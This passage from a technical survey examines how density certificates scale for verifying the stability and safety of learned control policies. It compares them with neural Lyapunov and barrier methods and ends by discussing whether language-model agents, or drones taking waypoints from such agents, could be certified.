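Abate distinguishes white-box models, whose equations are fully known, from grey-box models, which have uncertain parameters, and black-box models, which are known only through their inputs and outputs. If a proof treats a model as fully known and the model is wrong, the proof may guarantee little about the real machine.

Let the real system be F = F̂ + d, where F̂ is the model and d its error, with |d| ≤ c₁ and |∇·d| ≤ c₂ as in the robustness theorem of Moyalan and colleagues. The repaired condition for that theorem, divided by ρ, is

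∇(log ρ)·F̂ + ∇·F̂ > c₁|∇ log ρ| + c₂.

The model F̂ = −x in the plane, with ρ = |x|⁻⁴, shows what the two bounds cost. The left-hand side is 2 and |∇ log ρ| is 4/|x|, so the inequality holds only for

|x| > 4c₁/(2 − c₂).

With c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.5, the density proves convergence only to within about 0.027 of the target. The Lyapunov function |x|² gives a bound of 0.01 and doesn't need c₂. Some of this distance is unavoidable, because a constant error of 0.01 moves the rest state by 0.01.

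The error often shrinks near the target. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) allows for this by bounding the disturbance with a function of the state. If |d| ≤ κ|x| in the example above, the density condition becomes 4κ + c₂ < 2, which no longer excludes any states near the target.

The bound c₂ is harder to obtain than c₁, because a model can fit measured velocities closely and still have the wrong derivatives. Known structure helps. In the polynomial models of Zheng and colleagues, the velocity and its divergence are both linear in the coefficients, so measurements that bound the coefficients also bound both errors. Their safety proof can ignore the divergence of later disturbances, but a convergence proof would have to include it.

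The timing of control updates can also make the real system behave differently from the model. For ẋ = u with u = −50x, the density ρ = x⁻² has the production 50/x², which proves convergence. But if a digital controller updates u only every 0.05 time units and holds it constant in between, each update multiplies x by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the state alternates in sign and grows in magnitude. A proof for this controller has to use the map from one update to the next and the density condition for discrete steps.

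## Can density certificates scale to high-dimensional learned policies?

Most of the proofs so far involve one, two or three state variables. A free-flying drone has 12, for its position, its orientation and the speeds at which they change, and a humanoid robot has dozens. To certify such a machine, an engineer has to represent ρ in a computer, find a suitable ρ and prove that it satisfies the required inequalities. The computing resources needed for these steps grow at very different rates with the number of state variables, n.

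### Representing, finding and proving

The memory needed to represent polynomials grows quickly with the number of variables. To prove that a polynomial of degree eight is a sum of squares, a solver needs a Gram matrix with one row for each monomial of degree four or less. There are 210 such monomials in 6 variables, 1,820 in 12 and about 4.6 million in 100. The polynomial itself has 3,003 coefficients in 6 variables and 125,970 in 12. Standard interior-point solvers build a matrix with one row and column per coefficient, which takes up about 72 megabytes for 6 variables and 127 gigabytes for 12.

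Grids grow even faster with dimension. With 100 points per axis, a grid has 10⁴ cells in 2 dimensions and 10¹² in 6. Rantzer and Prajna's example of a boat on a river needed a grid of about 10,000 points. At the same resolution, a system with 6 state variables would need several terabytes just to store the density ρ.

A neural network's parameter count grows slowly with the number of state variables. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,417 weights and biases if it takes 2 state variables as input, and 10,689 if it takes 100.

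Searching for a suitable network is less reliable than searching for a polynomial, because the polynomial search is convex, whereas training may fail even if a suitable network exists. A fixed number of training samples also covers the state space more sparsely as its dimension n grows. SciML trained its Lyapunov function on 5,000 states. On a regular grid, that would be about 70 points per axis in two dimensions but only 2 per axis in 12.

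The proof still takes a lot of computation for networks too. Cutting a box in half along every axis produces 64 smaller boxes in 6 dimensions and about a million in 20. Branch and bound makes only the cuts it needs, so the actual number of boxes depends on the inequality's margin.

### Densities get steeper as the dimension grows

Densities also have a disadvantage compared with Lyapunov functions, because their values can span a much larger range in high dimensions. For F(x) = −x in n dimensions, the density ρ(x) = |x|⁻²ᵅ works only if 2α exceeds n. With n = 100, ρ grows by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰ between |x| = 1 and |x| = 0.1. The Lyapunov function |x|² changes by a factor of 100 over the same distance, whatever the dimension.

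A different formula for ρ would not help. The volume of every patch of states shrinks at the relative rate n, so by the growth identity any positive density must grow at a relative rate above n along each trajectory. Going from |x| = 1 to |x| = 0.1 takes ln 10 time units, so the density again grows by a factor of at least 10ⁿ. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so if n is 39 or more, a density that equals 1 at |x| = 1 overflows by the time the trajectory reaches |x| = 0.1.

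A network that outputs log ρ avoids the overflow. For n = 100, log ρ rises by just over 230 on the same trip, and dividing the divergence condition by ρ leaves 2α − n > 0. Choosing α well above the minimum also leaves room for errors in the bounds.

Working with log ρ helps less when some variables settle much more slowly than others, as in robots with fast motors and heavy, slow-moving bodies. Suppose 99 variables decay at rate 1 and one decays at rate 0.01. Volume shrinks at rate 99.01, but a state on the slow axis takes about 230 time units to get from 1 to 0.1. Any density that is positive on that axis must grow by a factor of more than 10⁹⁹⁰⁰ between those points, so log ρ rises by about 22,800. With ρ = |x|⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the left-hand side of the condition, divided by ρ, is 100 − 99.01 = 0.99 on the slow axis and about 9,900 on the others. A 1% error in the 100 is enough to invalidate the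 proof on the slow axis.

### The trace of the policy's Jacobian

The divergence of F is the trace of its Jacobian, the sum of the n diagonal entries. If F is a network learned from data, computing the trace exactly takes n differentiation passes through that network. Known dynamics require fewer passes, because the policy's derivatives appear only in the terms ∇πⱼ·gⱼ, one for each control input. A drone with 12 state variables and four rotors then needs four passes instead of 12.

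Training can use a random estimate of the trace instead. Hutchinson's estimator computes v·Jv, where J is the Jacobian and each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1. The result equals the trace on average and takes a single pass to compute for any dimension n. But one estimate can be far off. If J has the rows (−1, 3) and (3, −1), the trace is −2, while the estimator returns 4 half of the time and −8 the other half. Such errors can average out over many training steps, but they mean the estimate can't serve as a proof.

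A verifier has to bound the trace over a whole box, and the errors in its bounds on the diagonal entries add up. If the bound on each of 100 entries is loose by 0.1, the bound on their sum is loose by 10.

### What other neural certificates have reached

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verified barrier functions with smooth tanh units for systems with two to four state variables. The method carries linear bounds backwards through the network's gradient, which is a product of one matrix per layer. It bounds each product ab using lower limits a₀ ≤ a and b₀ ≤ b, which give ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀. It divides the state space into simplices (triangles, in the plane) and splits the inconclusive ones along their longest edge.

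Verification with this method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for two networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal. A larger network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. The slowest case took 2,147 seconds and required 3.0 million regions, although its network had only two hidden layers of 64 units. The larger network required 9,142 regions, so the difficulty of the inequality mattered more than the size of the network.

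These barrier conditions require only that some admissible control input keep the system safe, so they contain no policy network. A density check could apply the same kind of gradient bounds to the policy's Jacobian, but it would also have to bound the density's gradient.

In *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation*, a satisfiability solver took 700 seconds to verify a Lyapunov-barrier function for the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator with one obstacle, and 300 seconds with two. The verified region does not reach the edge of the true safe region. Near that edge, the function is almost equal to its limiting value of 1, so small numerical errors can change the sign of its rate of change. None of the examples includes a learned policy.

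Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, relax the Lyapunov condition for discrete-time systems so that V may rise at some steps, as long as a weighted average over the next M steps is below its present value. They trained small policies, with two or four layers of eight units, together with their certificates, and verified them with α,β-CROWN.

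For a drone in a vertical plane, which has six state variables, the certified volume grew from 103.3 with M = 1 to 113.5 with M = 3, still only about 4% of the searched region. For a pendulum it grew from 42.9 to 89.6 (about 16% of the region), and for a vehicle on a circular path from 21.8 to 23.9 (66%). But the relaxed condition lets a trajectory leave the certified set for up to two steps before returning when M = 3. Verification also takes longer because the verifier has to bound several future states at once.

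For policies already trained with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, Long and colleagues tested the condition only at sampled states. It held at all 10,000 states sampled for a pendulum swing-up task and all 1,000,000 sampled for a cart-pole swing-up task.

For the pendulum, however, the condition cannot hold everywhere if the policy is continuous, because there must then be a second rest state. The motor is too weak to hold the pendulum horizontal, so there must be one near the bottom. V does not change over time at this state, so the weighted average cannot be lower than V's current value. By continuity, the condition also fails in a small region around the state, which all 10,000 samples missed. A density could cover the state if volume expands there, as it normally does under a swing-up policy, which pushes in the direction of motion near the bottom.

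In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) proved a weaker property for fixed policies. They looked for a forward-invariant set, which no trajectory leaves. An invertible network maps the state space to new coordinates, and training adjusts this map until a fixed cube appears to be invariant. The verifier α,β-CROWN then has to prove that a single time step keeps every state in the cube inside it.

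This worked for all 45 policies that Song and colleagues tried. The 20 policies for a pendulum and the 20 for a cart with a pole had 128 neurons each, and the 5 for a planar aircraft with six state variables had 24 each. In their tests, an earlier method that normally adjusts the policy as well found no set for any of the 45 when the policy was kept fixed.

The median set for the pendulum had 73% of the volume that experts had asked for, and the median for the cart had 39%. The aircraft sets had only 0.016% to 0.025%. They typically extend at least half as far as intended along five of the six axes, but they fill only about 0.3% of the smallest box that contains them, whereas a six-dimensional ball fills 8% of its box. They must therefore be thin and slanted, so a pilot could not choose a starting state by checking each variable separately. The proof covers the discrete-time model and guarantees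 that the aircraft stays in the set, but not that it converges to a target.

### The largest density results

Densities have reached higher dimensions than these certificates, but only in simulation. For a point robot in free space, the density |x|⁻²ᵅ works in any number of dimensions if α is large enough. For more complicated dynamics, proofs so far involve only a few variables.

| Work | Property | State variables | Evidence |
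|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | Safety under some choice of control | 2 to 4 | Proof |
| *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* | Stability and safety, no learned policy | 2 | Proof |
| Long and colleagues | Convergence, policy trained with its certificate | 2 and 6 | Proof |
| Long and colleagues | Convergence, given policies | 2 and 4 | Sampled states |
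| Song and colleagues | Staying in a set, given policies | 2, 4 and 6 | Proof |
| Huang and colleagues | Convergence, polynomial density and policy | 3 | Proof |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Convergence, neural density and policy | 2 | Solver check on a bounded region |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Avoidance and arrival, hand-built density | 8 | Simulation |
| Meng and colleagues | Prediction of where states will be | up to 16 | Comparison with simulations |

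The planner for the eight-variable underwater vehicle enforces only an approximate density condition, and the predictions for 16 variables are not certificates. Neither result shows that the divergence condition can be proved for a neural policy with that many variables.

### Chains of certificates

Dividing the task into stages can simplify a proof. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) train a series of certificates separately for a spacecraft controller and verify them jointly. In such a chain, each certificate proves that the system reaches a region where the next one applies. Within a stage, the certificate V must fall by at least ε at every step until the spacecraft reaches the goal, and it must be higher at unsafe states than at any point on the way.

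They also simplify each certificate by filtering. If a state is in the goal or the unsafe set, a short program returns a fixed low or high value without running the network. The condition on unsafe states then holds by construction, which leaves less to learn and verify. Hand-built densities similarly multiply ρ by a factor that is zero on obstacles.

Each stage in a chain of densities may fail for a set of initial states with zero volume. In continuous time these exceptions don't matter, because the states that a smooth flow carries into a zero-volume set also have zero volume. But a discrete-time policy with rectified linear units may send a whole region to a single point. If that point is an exception for the next density, every trajectory from the region fails. A discrete-time chain therefore also needs a proof that no stage collapses volume in this way.

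Each certificate in a chain has an easier job, but it still depends on all n variables.

### Structure and reduced models

Some systems split into independent parts that can be certified separately. Ten drones that each move in a vertical plane and do not influence each other have 60 state variables in total, but ten separate proofs in six variables are enough. If almost every initial state of each drone leads to its target, then almost every combination of initial states leads all ten drones to their targets.

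Coupling can undo such proofs. In the system

ẏ = −y + 2z,  ż = −z + 2y,

each variable converges to zero if the other stays at zero. But if y = z, both grow at rate 1. The divergence is −2 with or without the coupling, so the term ∇(log ρ)·F has to account for it. A proof then needs either a joint density or a bound on how strongly each part can disturb the others.

Another option is to certify a simpler model, such as the point that many navigation controllers use to represent the robot. If the robot always stays within a distance ε of the point, a proof that the point avoids every obstacle enlarged by ε also proves that the robot avoids the original obstacles.

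Convergence from almost every state is harder to transfer from the point to the robot. Suppose the line y = 0 separates the routes to the left and right of an obstacle, and ẏ = y near the line. Almost every trajectory of the point then moves away from the line. But a tracking error that adds −2y to this rate changes it to ẏ = −y, which pulls the robot back towards the line, even though the error is arbitrarily small close to the line. The tracking controller responds to the robot's state, so its errors may depend on y in this way.

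### Statistical guarantees

Guarantees from whole test runs don't depend on the number of state variables, so 10,000 successful runs give the same bound on the failure rate with 200 variables as with 2. But this bound comes from the runs alone, so a density adds nothing to it.

Checking a density's inequalities at sampled points becomes less informative as the state dimension n grows. In 10 dimensions, a box a tenth as wide as the state space along every axis fills 10⁻¹⁰ of the volume, so a million uniform random samples have a 99.99% chance of missing it. If the box surrounds the target, every successful trajectory has to enter it, so a violation there could affect all of them.

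### Which agents meet the assumptions?

Rantzer's theorem requires a closed-loop system with known, sufficiently smooth equations and finitely many real-valued state variables. Drones, spacecraft and electric motors nearly meet these conditions if their policies are continuous and engineers can bound the modelling errors.

Some systems take extra work to certify. When a walking robot's foot hits the ground, the robot's velocity changes abruptly, so a proof has to treat impacts separately. If a policy has memory, that memory is part of the state, so a recurrent network with 256 memory units adds 256 variables. Certifying a policy that acts on camera images requires a model of the images the camera would produce in every state, including the effects of changes in lighting and surroundings.

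Agents that act through language and software do not currently meet these assumptions. Their state includes text, files, remote servers and the people who answer their messages, and nobody has equations for how all of these respond. Text also changes in discrete steps, so the divergence condition cannot apply.

One could count states instead of measuring volume. For a deterministic agent with finitely many states, the discrete density condition requires ρ at each state outside the target to exceed the sum of ρ over all states that lead to it in one step. Such a ρ exists exactly when every state eventually leads to the target. If the agent could cycle among states outside the target, ρ would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value. But if the states are texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them, and checking the condition at one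 text would require finding every text that leads to it in one step. This version still needs a precise description of how the agent's environment responds.

A density could still certify a physical controller that takes commands from such an agent. Suppose a language model sends waypoints to a drone. Each waypoint c gives a different closed-loop system F_c, so the drone is a switched system whose mode the language model sets. A common barrier density, like the one Kıvılcım and colleagues found for two modes, would prove that the drone avoids the unsafe set whichever allowed waypoints the language model sends. The verifier can treat c as an additional input, so it doesn't need to model how the language model selects waypoints.
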